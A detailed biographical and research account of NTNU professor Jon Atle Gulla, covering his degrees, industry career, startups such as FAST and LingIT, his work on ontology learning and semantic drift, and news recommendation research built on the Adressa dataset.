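# Jon Atle Gulla: career, research and leadership of the Norwegian AI centre NorwAI

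## Education, industry posts and professorship

Jon Atle Gulla is a professor in the Department of Computer Science at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, and director of the Norwegian Research Center for AI Innovation (NorwAI). He researches software that works with human language. He trained in both computer science and linguistics, and worked in industry from 1997 until he became a professor in 2002. The main sources for his career are NTNU's current profile of him, *Jon Atle Gulla*, and older pages on the department's server that he signed, so the account is largely his own. Outside sources confirm parts of it, chiefly the sales of the companies.

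Several terms recur throughout his work. Information retrieval is the study of how to find documents that answer a user's need, as a search engine does. An ontology is a formal list, which software can read, of the concepts in a field and the relations between them; one for oil equipment might record that a choke is a kind of valve. A recommender system predicts which items, such as news articles, a user will want. A language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict what comes next, and so can write, answer questions and summarize. NorwAI is an SFI, a Norwegian centre for research-based innovation that the Research Council of Norway and the centre's partners fund together for up to eight years.

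### Degrees

Gulla has four degrees. The first is an MSc from the Norwegian Institute of Technology, awarded in 1988. His thesis, *Illocutionary Interlocution Systems*, concerned explanation-based learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program generalizes from a single example by using prior knowledge of the field to explain why the example fits a concept. Gulla addressed the difficulties that arise when this prior knowledge has gaps. The title suggests an early interest in dialogue, since philosophers use "illocutionary" to describe what a speaker does in saying something, such as asking or promising.

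He stayed at the same institute for a PhD, which he finished in 1993 with the thesis *Explanation Generation in Information Systems Engineering*. In it he used linguistic theories to produce explanations of system models that suited the reader.

NTNU now gives the subject of these two degrees as computer science, and the Norwegian version of the profile, NTNU's *Jon Atle Gulla*, gives it as *datateknologi*, roughly "computer technology". An older NTNU page listed both degrees under information systems, which was also the subject of Gulla's professorship. The years and institution are the same everywhere, so this looks like a change of label. The older label fits the title of the doctoral thesis well, but is a weaker fit for a master's thesis on machine learning.

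Two years after the doctorate, Gulla took a second master's degree, this time in linguistics, at the University of Trondheim. The thesis was *A Proposal for Linking LFG F-Structures to a Conceptual Semantics* (1995). LFG, or lexical-functional grammar, is a theory of syntax in which a sentence's f-structure records its grammatical functions, such as subject and object. Gulla proposed a way to link the f-structure to a representation of the sentence's meaning.

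Gulla completed his fourth degree, an MSc in management, at London Business School in 2003 on a Sloan fellowship. His thesis, *Computas: Using Strategic Modeling to Explore the Opportunities for International Expansion*, dealt with the modelling and simulation of fast-growing software companies. An NTNU page about his research lists Computas among the funders of a project he led from 2007 to 2011 on access to information in the petroleum and construction industries.

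### From Darmstadt to Trondheim

After his linguistics degree, Gulla worked as a research scientist from 1996 to 1997 at GMD in Darmstadt, a German research institute that later became part of Fraunhofer. He worked on dialogue models for information retrieval, which describe how a search system might hold a conversation with its user. He had probably begun working with his collaborators there before he took the job. His entry in dblp, an independent computer science bibliography, includes a 1995 paper on dialogue strategies for retrieval with Ulrich Thiel, Adrian Müller and Adelheit Stein, and all three also co-authored related work with him in 1997.

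From 1997 to 2000, Gulla left research to work in Brussels as a senior consultant and project manager at the industrial group Norsk Hydro, on large SAP projects. SAP's software lets a big company run its accounts, purchasing, stock and other routine business in one system, and installing it usually requires people to change how they work. Gulla continued to publish, partly about this job. NTNU lists a 1999 conference talk with Rune Mollan on introducing SAP in an organization with several national cultures, and the dblp bibliography lists a 2000 paper with Terje Brasethvik on the difficulties of modelling a business during large reorganizations. One of Gulla's companies later used SAP data as its raw material.

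In 2000 the Norwegian search company Fast Search & Transfer (FAST) bought Elexir Sprachtechnologie, a Munich firm that made language software, and put Gulla in charge of it. Sources differ on his title (managing director, general manager or chief executive of the German subsidiary), but they plainly refer to the same job. Elexir's task was to write the linguistic components of FAST's web search engine.

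NTNU hired Gulla as a professor of information systems in 2002, so his London degree overlapped with the start of the professorship. He was deputy head of what was then the Department of Computer and Information Science in 2009–2010, head from 2010 to 2012, and deputy head again in 2012–2013. He and a colleague also led the Web Intelligence and Semantics Laboratory, whose members came from two of the department's research groups, one in data management and one in information systems.

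Much of the research funding in the first decade went to projects with industrial partners. NTNU lists projects with the oil company Statoil, the classification company Det Norske Veritas and Deutsche Telekom, among others, as well as one under a European Commission programme that involved Stanford and Cambridge. Two of the listed projects were SFIs, so Gulla was familiar with this kind of centre before NorwAI. One served the petroleum industry. FAST, his former employer, led the other, Information Access Disruptions, which ran from 2006 to 2014 with a budget of about NOK 240 million.

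His teaching has covered the same subjects. The older NTNU page lists him as responsible for courses in information retrieval, text mining, the semantic web (web content with machine-readable meaning), project management and information systems engineering. The current list includes only recommender systems, the semantic web, and a project course in which students work for an outside customer.

### Four companies

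NTNU credits Gulla with a part in four technology startups. He joined FAST through Elexir, as a manager, and co-founded the other three.

FAST is by far the largest of them. It started in 1997 and grew out of nearly twenty years of research on search technology at NTNU, in particular Arne Halaas's work on searching with special-purpose hardware. On an NTNU page about his business activities, Gulla writes that the software side, a public web search engine at alltheweb.com, gradually drew more attention than the hardware. He says it was one of the world's two largest search engines at the time, but does not specify by what measure.

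FAST was sold in two parts, and Gulla's figures for both are accurate. He says the advertising company Overture bought the web search business for $70 million in 2003. Internet News' *Overture to Buy FAST Web Search Unit* (2003) reports that Overture agreed to pay that sum in cash and up to $30 million more over three years, depending on results. MediaPost's *Overture Completes Acquisition Of Fast* (2003) confirms the cash payment. FAST kept its enterprise business, which sold companies software for searching their own documents, until Microsoft bought it in 2008.

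Sources give two prices for Microsoft's purchase of FAST. Boulton (2008), in *Microsoft Gets Up to Speed on Enterprise Search*, reported $1.2 billion, which was the approximate value of Microsoft's January 2008 offer of 19 kroner a share, or NOK 6.6 billion in total (Microsoft, 2008). NTNU and Gulla give $1.3 billion, the price of the completed purchase. Microsoft's *Notes to Financial Statements* record that the company acquired all of FAST's shares for that amount on April 24, 2008, and list the net assets acquired at $1,274 million. Because the bid was in kroner, a fall of a few percent in the dollar between January and April would be enough to explain the difference.

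The $1.3 billion figure on Gulla's profile is easy to overinterpret. He had been a professor for about six years when Microsoft paid that sum for FAST, and the search engine for which the Munich group had written its software had already been sold to Overture in 2003 for a small fraction of the price.

LingIT came more directly out of the university. Gulla and Torbjørn Nordgård, a professor of linguistics at NTNU, set it up in Trondheim in 2001, apparently while Gulla was still running Elexir. Its first products included a spell-checker that Nordgård had developed and a system by the computer scientist Tore Amble that answered questions in Norwegian and English. Gulla sat on the board until 2003 and remained one of the main shareholders for years afterwards. By his account, the company's revenue passed NOK 15 million in 2009.

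The company's business narrowed over time. Verdane, a Nordic investment firm, describes Lingit (as the name is now usually written) as a maker of software that helps people with dyslexia with spelling, vocabulary and reading inside ordinary word processors. In 2012 it merged with Include, a competitor from Bergen. Revenue in 2016 was NOK 30.6 million, about twice the 2009 level, though some of that growth presumably came from the merger.

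According to NTNU, Verdane acquired LingIT in 2017. Stern-Peltz (2017) reported in *Verdane acquires literacy software developer Lingit* that Verdane took 85.5% and the founders kept 14.5%. Verdane did not disclose the price. It named Nordgård and Include's founder, Sverre Andreas Holbye, as the founders and did not mention Gulla, so it is unclear whether he kept a share. In March 2021 Texthelp (2021), a Belfast company in the same field, announced that it had bought the Lingit Group, which by then had close to 50 people. Verdane stayed on as a minority owner of the combined business.

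Businesscape, the third company, made tools for process mining. As van der Aalst explains in *Process Mining*, this technique combines models of business processes with event data already in a company's information systems to show how its processes actually run. For example, these systems record each time someone enters, approves or pays an invoice. Software can link thousands of such records to show the routes invoices take, including detours, and where they get stuck. Businesscape sold its tools to large enterprises and also applied process mining to the movements of goods with radio-frequency tags.

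Gulla founded Businesscape in 2004 with Atle Onsmoen-Prange, Ole Andreas Hegle and Jon Espen Ingvaldsen. The company was closely linked to research. In 2005 the four founders published a paper on reconstructing actual business flows from transactions in enterprise systems, and Ingvaldsen and Gulla later wrote several more about SAP data. The business stayed small. According to Gulla's NTNU page, revenue was about NOK 3 million in 2009 and the technology was still under development. Gulla chaired the company from 2004 to 2011, for part of that time while also running a university department, and then remained on the board. Businesscape closed in 2016.

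The last of the four, Mito.ai, later Strise.ai, dates from the same year. NTNU describes its product as real-time monitoring and analysis of the media, and lists Gulla as a co-founder with an "exit in 2017". His earlier project, Contextual, aimed to turn research on the automatic monitoring of company news into a commercial product. Strise may well have come out of that project because the subjects are so similar, though NTNU does not connect the two.

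"Exit" here must mean Gulla's own departure, because the company carried on. StartupLab's *Strise* lists the company as having 51 to 200 employees and automating regulated firms' anti-money-laundering checks. Banks use Strise to identify their customers and those customers' ultimate owners. This is quite different from media monitoring, but it still depends on gathering facts about companies from many sources.

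It is less certain that Gulla co-founded Strise, because NTNU's profile is the only source for the claim. *Strise*, a page by the investment firm Atomico, names Marit Rødevand, Sigve Søråsen and Patrick Skjennum as founders, but not Gulla. Investors often list only the founders who stayed, so a co-founder who left within about a year could be left out.

### Academies, publications and supervision

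According to NTNU, Gulla is a member of NTVA, Norway's academy for the technological sciences, and DKNVS, the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences and Letters. NTNU does not give the years he joined.

The university also credits him with close to 150 international publications. That is plausible, because the computer science bibliography dblp lists 100 conference and workshop papers and 22 journal articles up to 2025, plus five edited volumes, and it will miss some book chapters and work in neighbouring fields. NTNU also reports that he has supervised around 70 master's students, 30 doctoral students and 10 postdoctoral researchers, but there is no outside source for these figures.

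## Research on language, search and ontologies

Much of Gulla's research between 1988 and about 2012 addressed the practical problem that people and computer systems describe the same things in different ways. He and his co-authors usually tested a method by running it on one company's material or by building a prototype.

### Explaining models and guiding searches

Before programmers build an information system, analysts often draw a conceptual model, a diagram of the things the system will keep track of and how they are related. The future users are supposed to check this diagram, but many cannot read the notation. In *The MODELEXPLAINER*, Lavoie, Rambow and Reiter cite a 1990 experiment by Kim in which experienced analysts drew models, and sophisticated users who were new to the notation checked them. Both groups got the meaning wrong 25% to 70% of the time, depending on the part of the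 model.

In his doctoral work, Gulla wrote software that explained such models in ordinary prose. It was part of PPP, a set of tools for designing information systems, which he and two colleagues had presented in 1991. Such a program has to choose the facts that matter to a particular reader, put them in a sensible order and turn them into sentences. Linguistic theory helps with the order and the sentences. The title of a chapter Gulla published in 1997 mentions functional grammar, which analyses the parts of a clause by the purpose they serve, and rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text support one another, for example when one sentence gives the reason for another.

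Lavoie and colleagues, who count Gulla's program among the forerunners of their own, give an example of how prose can help. A university's data model allows a class section to belong to no course, or to several. An administrator misses this in the diagram but notices it when the software describes it in writing with examples, and the analyst then corrects the model. They also note that PPP's modelling language was complex and had few users outside research, which limited how widely Gulla's program could be used in practice. Kim's experiment is good evidence that people needed help with diagrams, but it did not test whether Gulla's explanations reduced their mistakes. Gulla published a more general version of the explanation component in *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* in 1996.

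In Darmstadt, Gulla turned from explaining a system to working out what its user wanted. *Mixed-initiative retrieval dialogues using abductive reasoning* (1997), written with Adelheit Stein, concerns software that follows a search as it happens and suggests what to do next, based on the user's goals and the dialogue so far. Either side can take the lead ("mixed initiative"), because people often change their goals during a search and the system cannot hold them to a fixed plan.

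Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it, as a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. For example, a user might search a picture archive for "jaguar", get photographs of both cars and animals, open none of them and return to the query form. Perhaps there were too many results, or perhaps the user wanted only the animals. If the user had searched for "leopard" a minute earlier, the second explanation would fit better, and the system could offer to leave out the cars. It leaves the choice to the user because an abductive conclusion can be wrong. The Darmstadt prototype showed that software could make such inferences during a search, but only trials with searchers could show whether the inferences helped people find more.

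### Linguistics in a web search engine

A web search engine handles far more text and users than a research prototype, so its language processing must be fast and use little computing power. In *Linguistics in Large-Scale Web Search*, Gulla, Auran and Risvik (2002) describe the language processing they built into FAST's engine. They observe that few large search engines had taken full advantage of linguistic techniques, despite intensive research.

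Some of the techniques they list work on web pages. Language identification determines a page's language, so the engine can apply the right rules and show users pages they can read. A filter detects offensive content. Normalization converts different spellings of a word, such as those with and without an accent, to a single form. Other techniques work on queries. Phrasing treats "New York" as one unit, and anti-phrasing drops phrases such as "where can I find", which don't identify the subject. Clustering groups similar results.

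Search engines also commonly use lemmatization, which reduces a word to its dictionary form so that a search for "mouse" also finds "mice". The search platform Vespa, the successor to FAST's web engine, has this feature. Auran (2008) writes in *Use of semantics in large scale vertical search* that Yahoo acquired Overture, the engine's new owner, in October 2003 and gave the Norwegian team the goal of building Vespa. According to Vespa's current documentation, the software splits text into words, normalizes accents and finds base forms, either by lemmatization or by stemming, which cuts off endings. These steps are meant to raise recall (the share of relevant documents that a search finds) without much loss of precision (the share of the documents found that are relevant). The 2002 paper lists only one of them, normalization, which is a standard technique, so the documentation does not show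 whether any of the Munich group's code survived.

Gulla also tried the opposite approach, a thorough grammatical analysis of texts on one narrow subject, which would have been impossible for the whole web. In the European project Deep Thought (2002–2004), NTNU wrote a grammar for Norwegian descriptions of hikes and a prototype that analysed their meaning, so that people could search for a hike by describing it.

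Even with lemmatization, an ordinary search engine treats a document as a "bag of words", a count of how often each word occurs. In lecture slides on search, Gulla uses the example query "Christmas trees". In the petroleum industry, a Christmas tree is an assembly of pipes and valves on top of a wellhead that controls the fluid from the well. A computer can get this meaning from an ontology but not from word counts.

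### Learning ontologies from documents

Building an ontology by hand is slow because experts in the field and specialists in modelling have to agree on every concept. Ontology learning uses software to produce a first draft from documents. *Using Association Rules to Learn Concept Relationships in Ontologies* (2008), by Gulla, Brasethvik and Kvarv, describes a tool that does this in two stages.

In the first stage, the software splits each document into words and sentences, labels each word with its part of speech and reduces it to its base form. It then collects every noun or unbroken series of nouns. "Project cost plan" qualifies, but "very large databases" does not, because it contains an adverb and an adjective. The phrases that occur often enough become candidate concepts.

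The second stage looks for pairs of related concepts. One method uses association rules, which retailers first used to find goods that customers buy together. Here each document corresponds to a shopping basket, and the concepts correspond to the goods. The support of a rule "A implies B" is the share of all documents that mention both A and B. Its confidence is the share of the documents mentioning A that also mention B.

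In an invented collection of 1,000 documents, 50 mention A, 40 mention B and 30 mention both. The support is 30/1,000, or 0.03. The confidence from A to B is 30/50, or 0.6, and from B to A it is 30/40, or 0.75. If A and B were unrelated, only about two documents would mention both by chance (50 × 40 / 1,000), so 30 is a strong sign of a connection. The tool keeps every rule whose support and confidence exceed the minimums the user sets.

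The other method is cosine similarity, which compares two lists of numbers, or vectors. For vectors x and y, the formula is

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ yᵢ²).

If neither vector contains negative numbers, their cosine lies between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (the same proportions throughout). In the invented example, each concept could have a vector of 1,000 entries, one per document, with a 1 if the document mentions the concept and a 0 if not. The cosine of A and B is then 30 / (√50 × √40), or about 0.67.

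The system in the 2008 test, built by Geir Solskinnsbakk, used richer vectors. A concept's vector listed the words that occurred near it, with extra weight for words in the same paragraph and still more for those in the same sentence. The weights came from tf.idf, a standard measure that is high for words frequent in one text but rare in the others. "Estimate", for example, might have a weight of 0.21 in the vector for Cost. Two concepts surrounded by similar words can therefore get a high cosine without ever appearing in the same document.

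The researchers tested both methods on project management at the oil company Statoil, where experts had already built an ontology of 142 concepts by hand. From a project management handbook of about 50,600 words, the tool extracted 196 concepts. Fifty of them matched the manual ontology exactly, and another 61 were abstractions of similar concepts. If both kinds count as correct, precision is about 57% and recall 78%. If only exact matches count, the figures fall to about 26% and 35%.

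The manual ontology had too few relations to check the suggested ones against, so four people with project management experience rated the suggested relations for a selection of concepts as "not related", "related" or "highly related". Gulla and colleagues counted the last two ratings as good.

| Relations suggested by | Good | Highly related |
|---|---|---|
| Association rules only | 82% | 7% |
| Cosine similarity only | 86% | 24% |
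| Both methods | 97% | 30% |

Association rules and cosine similarity found different kinds of relation. For the concept Cost, only association rules suggested general concepts such as "organization" and "result", while only cosine similarity suggested "cost baseline" and "actual cost", which the raters considered highly related. The researchers reasoned that a rule needs concepts that appear in many documents, which tend to be general, whereas tf.idf favours words that set a concept apart. They recommended combining the methods and keeping the relations that both suggest.

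That advice is reasonable, but the percentages probably overstate how well both methods work. Almost everything in project management has some connection with cost, and the raters did not judge randomly chosen pairs for comparison. The paper also makes a small error in dividing the 86% for cosine similarity into 24% very good and 65% ordinary good relations, which add up to 89%. A person still has to name each relation and decide whether one concept is a kind of the other or is connected with it in another way, because neither method can do this.

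The association-rule tool grew out of *Ontology Learning* (Kvarv, 2007), a master's thesis that Gulla and Brasethvik supervised. Kvarv found that the quality of the rules depended on accurate keyword extraction in the first stage.

### Semantic drift

An ontology can go out of date as a business changes. In *Semantic Drift in Ontologies* (2010), Gulla, Solskinnsbakk and colleagues proposed a way to detect gradual changes in what a concept means. They gave each concept a signature, a vector of the words and phrases people use to describe it at a given time, weighted by tf.idf. A low cosine similarity between a concept's old and new signatures suggests that its meaning has drifted.

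They distinguished two kinds of drift. Extrinsic drift is a change in what a concept refers to in the world, and intrinsic drift is a change in its position relative to other concepts. If all the concepts in an ontology drift together, their relations may still be correct and the ontology may need no revision.

The test case was the website of Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian risk management and certification company. The researchers treated each web page as a concept and its text as the description, which gave 227 concepts in 2004 and 369 in 2008. The signature of Consulting changed a great deal between those years, with a cosine similarity of only 0.27 between the two versions. Another concept, Seaskill, scored 0.45 and seemed fairly stable. In 2004 "process industry" was among the top phrases for Consulting, but by 2008 the concept had moved closer to software, information technology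 and risk management.

Some of this change may have been in the web page rather than the concept. The 2008 signature includes "friday last week", "new premises" and "norwegian competition authorities", which look like fragments of company news. Gulla and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a constant relationship between a concept and its text, and that short texts give unreliable statistics. If DNV had started putting news on its consulting page, the cosine would have fallen even if its consultants' work had not changed.

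Signatures also cannot show that a concept is missing, which is a serious gap when an ontology has grown by at least 142 concepts in four years. In the slides *Detecting Semantic Drift in Ontologies*, Gulla left new and disappearing concepts to ontology learning and used signatures to detect changes in hierarchy, relations and usage.

Wang, Schlobach and Klein cited the DNV paper in the year it appeared, in *What Is Concept Drift and How to Measure It?* (2010). *Concept drift and how to identify it* applied a different framework to much broader material than a single company's website. Its four case studies covered a political vocabulary, the general-purpose DBpedia ontology, a legal ontology and several biomedical ontologies.

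### Petroleum and SAP records

The largest ontology project in which Gulla had a leading role was the Integrated Information Platform (IIP), which ran from 2004 to 2007 with a budget of NOK 24 million. Companies that design, build and operate subsea equipment often use different terms for the same part, which makes it hard to exchange data. According to NTNU, the project aimed to create a single, unambiguous terminology for the subsea industry in OWL, a standard language for ontologies that allows software to draw conclusions from them. In the long term, this was meant to give onshore operation centres better real-time information and so increase production. The partners included Statoil, DNV, equipment makers and Gulla's former employer Norsk Hydro. Gulla coordinated NTNU's research on the semantic web. The project also developed applications for search, automatic notification and 3D visualization.

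A terminology standard is useful only if many companies adopt it, so the participation of so many firms was a strength. To know whether the ontology increased production, we would have to compare fields that used it with fields that did not use it.

The Statoil and DNV studies show that the methods can run on a real company's texts and produce results that make sense to people who know the field. They don't show that the methods would work as well elsewhere, because another company's documents might be messier or its vocabulary less consistent. Gulla's group did apply its ideas in other fields. In a project for Deutsche Telekom in 2008–2009, NTNU helped to develop an ontology-learning workbench for documents about films, and a news-monitoring system from 2006 used association rules to connect companies, products and people. This is some evidence that the ideas work in different fields, but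 a proper test would apply the same method and the same ratings to several of them.

Gulla also worked on process mining, the technique behind Businesscape. An SAP system normally stores the orders, deliveries and invoices for a purchase in separate tables, so the software first has to find the records that belong together and put them in chronological order. NTNU lists a 2007 paper by Jon Espen Ingvaldsen and Gulla on preparing SAP data in this way on a large scale, and one from 2008 on a tool that borrowed ideas from search engines.

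In a hypothetical company with 1,000 purchases, the software might find that 900 went from order to delivery to invoice, while in the other 100 someone entered the order only after the goods had arrived. A manager who relied on the official process model would miss those 100. Ingvaldsen and Gulla later added ontologies, calling the approach semantic process mining, and published a paper on its industrial application in 2012. An ontology lets an analyst ask about a general category, such as purchasing documents, without knowing the code for each type.

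The SAP work was probably the closest Gulla's research came to everyday business use, since he and Ingvaldsen were also selling process mining through their company. This let them test whether customers would pay for it, but also gave them a commercial interest in good results. The records are also incomplete, since they show that an order came late but not the phone call in which someone agreed to the purchase.

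## News recommendation and the Adressa dataset

In 2012 Gulla began to move his research from company documents to newspapers. Recommending news is much like search, except that readers type no query, so the software has to infer what they want from what they have read before. The move also gave the group logs of what millions of visitors did on a newspaper's website, whereas the ontology studies had relied on a few raters and one company's texts.

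### Why news is hard to recommend

News goes out of date much faster than books or films. *Recommending news in traditional media companies* (Gulla, Svendsen and colleagues, 2021) gives figures from the logs of four Norwegian newspapers for August to October 2014. At Adresseavisen, the Trondheim newspaper, and Dagbladet, which both cover general news, the average click came a little over half a day after publication. At Dagsavisen, which concentrates on politics, and Vårt Land, which has a religious perspective, the average was more than two days. Health articles in Adresseavisen lasted almost four times as long as general news, so a rule that dropped every story after a day would suit some sections but harm others.

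A new article also has no readers yet, which researchers call the cold-start problem. Software that relies on other people's clicks may need several hours to collect enough of them, and by then much of the short period in which people read a typical story has passed.

Newspaper readers rarely rate articles the way users of film sites rate films, so news recommendation software has to use implicit signals, such as clicks and reading time. These signals are easy to misread, since someone may spend two minutes on a page because it is interesting or because they were interrupted.

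Interests also vary with place and time. Zhang, Liu and Gulla (2019), in *Dynamic attention-integrated neural network for session-based news recommendation*, found that readers favour news from their own area, so someone in Oslo reads more about Oslo than people elsewhere do. Few people read financial news after six in the evening. Readers also change topic within a visit, which typically covers only six to eight stories. At Dagbladet they were almost four times as likely to go from political to international news as the reverse, and after an international story they chose sport only 0.7% of the time. The site's layout may explain part of this.

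### SmartMedia, RecTech and INRA

Gulla's group worked on these problems in SmartMedia, a programme that NTNU set up in 2012 with the Scandinavian media industry. The group thought that mobile news apps used rather simple strategies, and wanted to combine time, place and personal preferences in one recommender.

One SmartMedia project, REX, had a budget of about €4.7 million, with support from the Research Council of Norway, Adresseavisen and Cxense. Cxense, which later became part of Piano, sold user profiling and recommendation services to media companies. The plan was to recognize the people and places in each article, look them up in open databases, and match them with continuously updated reader profiles. NTNU's dataset pages refer to a project called RecTech, which seems to be the same one, since the subject and partners match. The media group Polaris Media owned the project and Cxense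 did most of the work on the recommender, so Gulla's group deserves credit for the research more than for the product.

The group also took part in the International Workshop on News Recommendation and Analytics (INRA), whose website NTNU hosted. Ingvaldsen, Özgöbek and Gulla gave a paper there in 2015, cited in *An Educational News Dataset for Recommender Systems* (Xing, Mohallick and colleagues, 2020). It suggested that readers like a recommender to favour fresh news, popular news and news from their own neighbourhood. The programme for the 2017 workshop in Leipzig lists a paper on the Adressa dataset by Gulla and three colleagues (NTNU, 2017). *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) counts INRA among the field's long-running workshops.

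### How the dataset came about

Researchers need records of real readers to test a news recommender, and few such records were public. Özgöbek, Shabib and Gulla published a paper on this problem in 2014. Xing and colleagues cite it to support the point that the MovieLens and Netflix film datasets are a doubtful substitute, because they have no cold-start problem. Among the public news datasets, one from Yahoo covered only two weeks, which was too short to learn anyone's long-term interests, and one from two Swiss newspapers did not link a reader's separate visits.

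Adresseavisen agreed to share its logs, and the researchers extracted them from Cxense's platform, which recorded the pages each reader opened. An entry contains an identifier for the reader, the time, the address and title of the page, the article's category and publication time, and the number of seconds the reader was active on the page. The full log also records when each session started and stopped, which page the reader came from, the reader's city, and the type of device.

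NTNU describes the readers as anonymized and allows only non-commercial use of the data. Each reader appears as a string of characters instead of a name, but the same string can link many visits. Gulla and colleagues print an entry that records someone in the small town of Verdal spending 23 seconds on the front page, using Chrome on Windows. One entry reveals very little, but three months of entries from one device there might be enough for a neighbour to recognize the reader.

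NTNU released two versions of the Adressa dataset in 2017. The smaller version covers one week, with 923 articles and 15,514 readers. NTNU (2018) counts 2,286,835 events in it, while Xing and colleagues count 2,717,915. NTNU says the larger version covers ten weeks, but Xing and colleagues date it from 1 January to 31 March 2017, which is almost thirteen weeks.

Counts for the larger version vary much more. Two of the counts below come from outside Norway. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2020) described this version in *MIND* when they released their own dataset. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the larger version to test a new method in *Modeling Stage-wise Evolution of User Interests for News Recommendation*.

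| Counted by | Readers | Articles | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTNU | not given | not given | 27,223,576 |
| Xing and colleagues | about 2 million | about 13,000 | about 20 million |
| Wu and colleagues | 3,083,438 | 48,486 | 27,223,576 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4,805,071 | 48,486 | 113,579,695 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 3,614,911 | 81,018 | 35,244,078 |

The figure of 27 million events fits the smaller version best, since 2.29 million a week is about 29 million in 90 days. Zhang and colleagues removed front-page visits and sessions with fewer than three events, but still had four times as many events. They probably started from a fuller log or counted events differently. Their text also gives 93,948 articles and 398,545 readers, which does not match their table. Two papers that report results "on Adressa" may therefore have used quite different data.

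Xing, Gulla and others later made a third version for teaching. It covers the 1,000 most active readers, 20,344 articles and 788,931 events, and has only nine fields. Students on NTNU's recommender course had spent much of their time filtering the data, and with this version they could spend it on algorithms instead.

Xing and colleagues also say that the teaching version is much denser than the one-week version (3.34% against 0.19%), meaning that its readers opened a larger share of the available articles. The second figure looks like a mistake. Dividing the one-week version's 2,717,915 events by its 923 × 15,514 possible pairs of article and reader gives 0.19, or 19%, so on these counts the one-week version is denser. The teaching version is still far denser than the full log, for which the same calculation with 27 million events gives about 0.02%.

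### One reading session

In an invented example, someone in Trondheim opens the newspaper on the way to work.

| Time | Page | Published | Active time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:40 | Front page | – | 10 s |
| 07:41 | Football club signs striker | 21:15 the day before | 95 s |
| 07:43 | Road closed after landslide | 06:50 | 8 s |
| 07:44 | Ski trails open for the weekend | 07:05 | 120 s |

A collaborative method compares articles by who read them, not by their text. Suppose 200 people have read the ski story. An article on waxing skis has 50 readers, 40 of whom also read the ski story, and a report on a murder trial has 800, of whom 60 did. The cosine formula that Gulla used for ontologies gives a similarity of 40 / √(200 × 50) = 0.40 for the waxing article and 60 / √(200 × 800) = 0.15 for the trial report. The method would recommend the waxing article, even though more of the ski story's readers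 opened the trial report. It could also link articles on unrelated subjects, such as skiing and house prices, if the same people read both. But it cannot recommend a story published a minute ago, because nobody has read it yet.

A content-based method builds a profile from the words and categories of the articles. If it weights them by active time, the ski story makes up about 54% of this reader's profile, football 43% and the road closure less than 4%. A report on a ski race can then get a high score the moment it appears, but the reader will keep getting skiing and football. The method would also treat eight seconds on the road closure as a lack of interest, when the reader may have learned everything they needed from the headline.

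Each method is strong where the other is weak, so many news recommenders combine them.

### A neural network for short visits

Subscribers make up only about 20% of the users in Adresseavisen's logs. For most of the others, a recommender has little data beyond the current visit. Zhang and colleagues designed a neural network, DAINN, that extracts more information from that visit and uses other data when available.

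DAINN first turns the text of each article into a vector, so that articles with similar content get similar vectors. To capture what is currently popular, it averages the article vectors from 150 recent clicks by other readers. The researchers had noticed that different people's sessions within the same minute were often extremely similar.

For the current visit, DAINN uses attention, a technique that gives some articles more weight than others. A small network gives each article a score g based on its content, the day of the week, the hour and the reader's location. The weight of article i is then

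exp(gᵢ) / Σ exp(gₖ),

where the sum runs over all the articles being compared. If the ski story scored 2, football 1 and the road closure 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An accidental click can therefore get a low weight instead of counting as much as the rest.

If the reader has a history, DAINN also builds a profile of long-term interests. It weights each click by exp(−λ × age), so older clicks count less. The researchers set λ to 0.2 for Adressa and 0.1 for their other two datasets, one of music listening and one of posts on the Chinese site Weibo. After five units of time, a click keeps 37% of its weight in Adressa and 61% in the other two. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a memory of earlier steps, then combines all this information to rank the articles the reader might open next.

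The researchers compared DAINN with five other methods at predicting the last click of every session. The simplest always recommended the most popular items, and two were established collaborative methods. The other two were neural networks: HRNN, which passes information from one session to the next, and NARM, which already used attention within a session.

They measured success by F1, which combines precision and recall, and by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct article. A correct article ranked third scores 1/3. DAINN beat the baselines by 3–5% on F1 and 2–5% on MRR.

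These gains are modest but worthwhile, particularly as NARM was a strong competitor. However, the test was easier than real use. The researchers held back only the last click of each session, so the methods could train on the rest of the three-month log, including clicks made after the moment of prediction. A method could therefore learn how popular a story later became, which no live system can know. All six methods had this advantage, so DAINN may still be the best of them, but the scores probably overstate how well any of them would recommend news in real use.

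### Adressa and MIND

In 2020 Wu and colleagues at Microsoft released MIND, which soon became the field's main dataset. It covers a million users of Microsoft News over six weeks in late 2019, with 161,013 articles and about 24 million clicks. MIND is roughly the size of Adressa, but its articles are in English, and it also records which articles each user saw on the home page without clicking.

Adressa does not record which articles each reader was shown, so a reader who did not open an article may have rejected it or never seen it. Researchers who need examples of unwanted articles usually pick them at random from those the reader did not open, and so may train the software to treat articles the reader never saw as ones they disliked.

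van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, examined research from 2022 to 2024. They found 171 technical papers that implemented and tested a news recommender. MIND appeared 98 times and Adressa 31 times, which made Adressa a clear second among the public news datasets.

Adressa's main advantage is its timing data. *Is This News Still Interesting to You?* (2025) tests a recommender that accounts for an article's lifetime. MIND has no publication times, so for that dataset the study had to use the time an article first appeared on someone's screen. Cheng and colleagues, who divide each reader's history into periods to follow changing interests, could compare periods of different lengths only on Adressa, where two weeks worked best.

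Cheng and colleagues' method reached an AUC of 0.80 on Adressa. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen clicked article above a randomly chosen unclicked one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best of the seven competing methods scored 0.66, and the other six scored only 0.50 to 0.54, which is surprisingly close to guessing for established methods. One of the seven, NRMS, had an AUC of 0.68 on MIND in Wu and colleagues' tests, whereas no method reached 0.59 on MIND in the 2026 paper. The two papers divided the data differently, which may explain part of the gap, but weak baselines may account for much of the improvement on Adressa.

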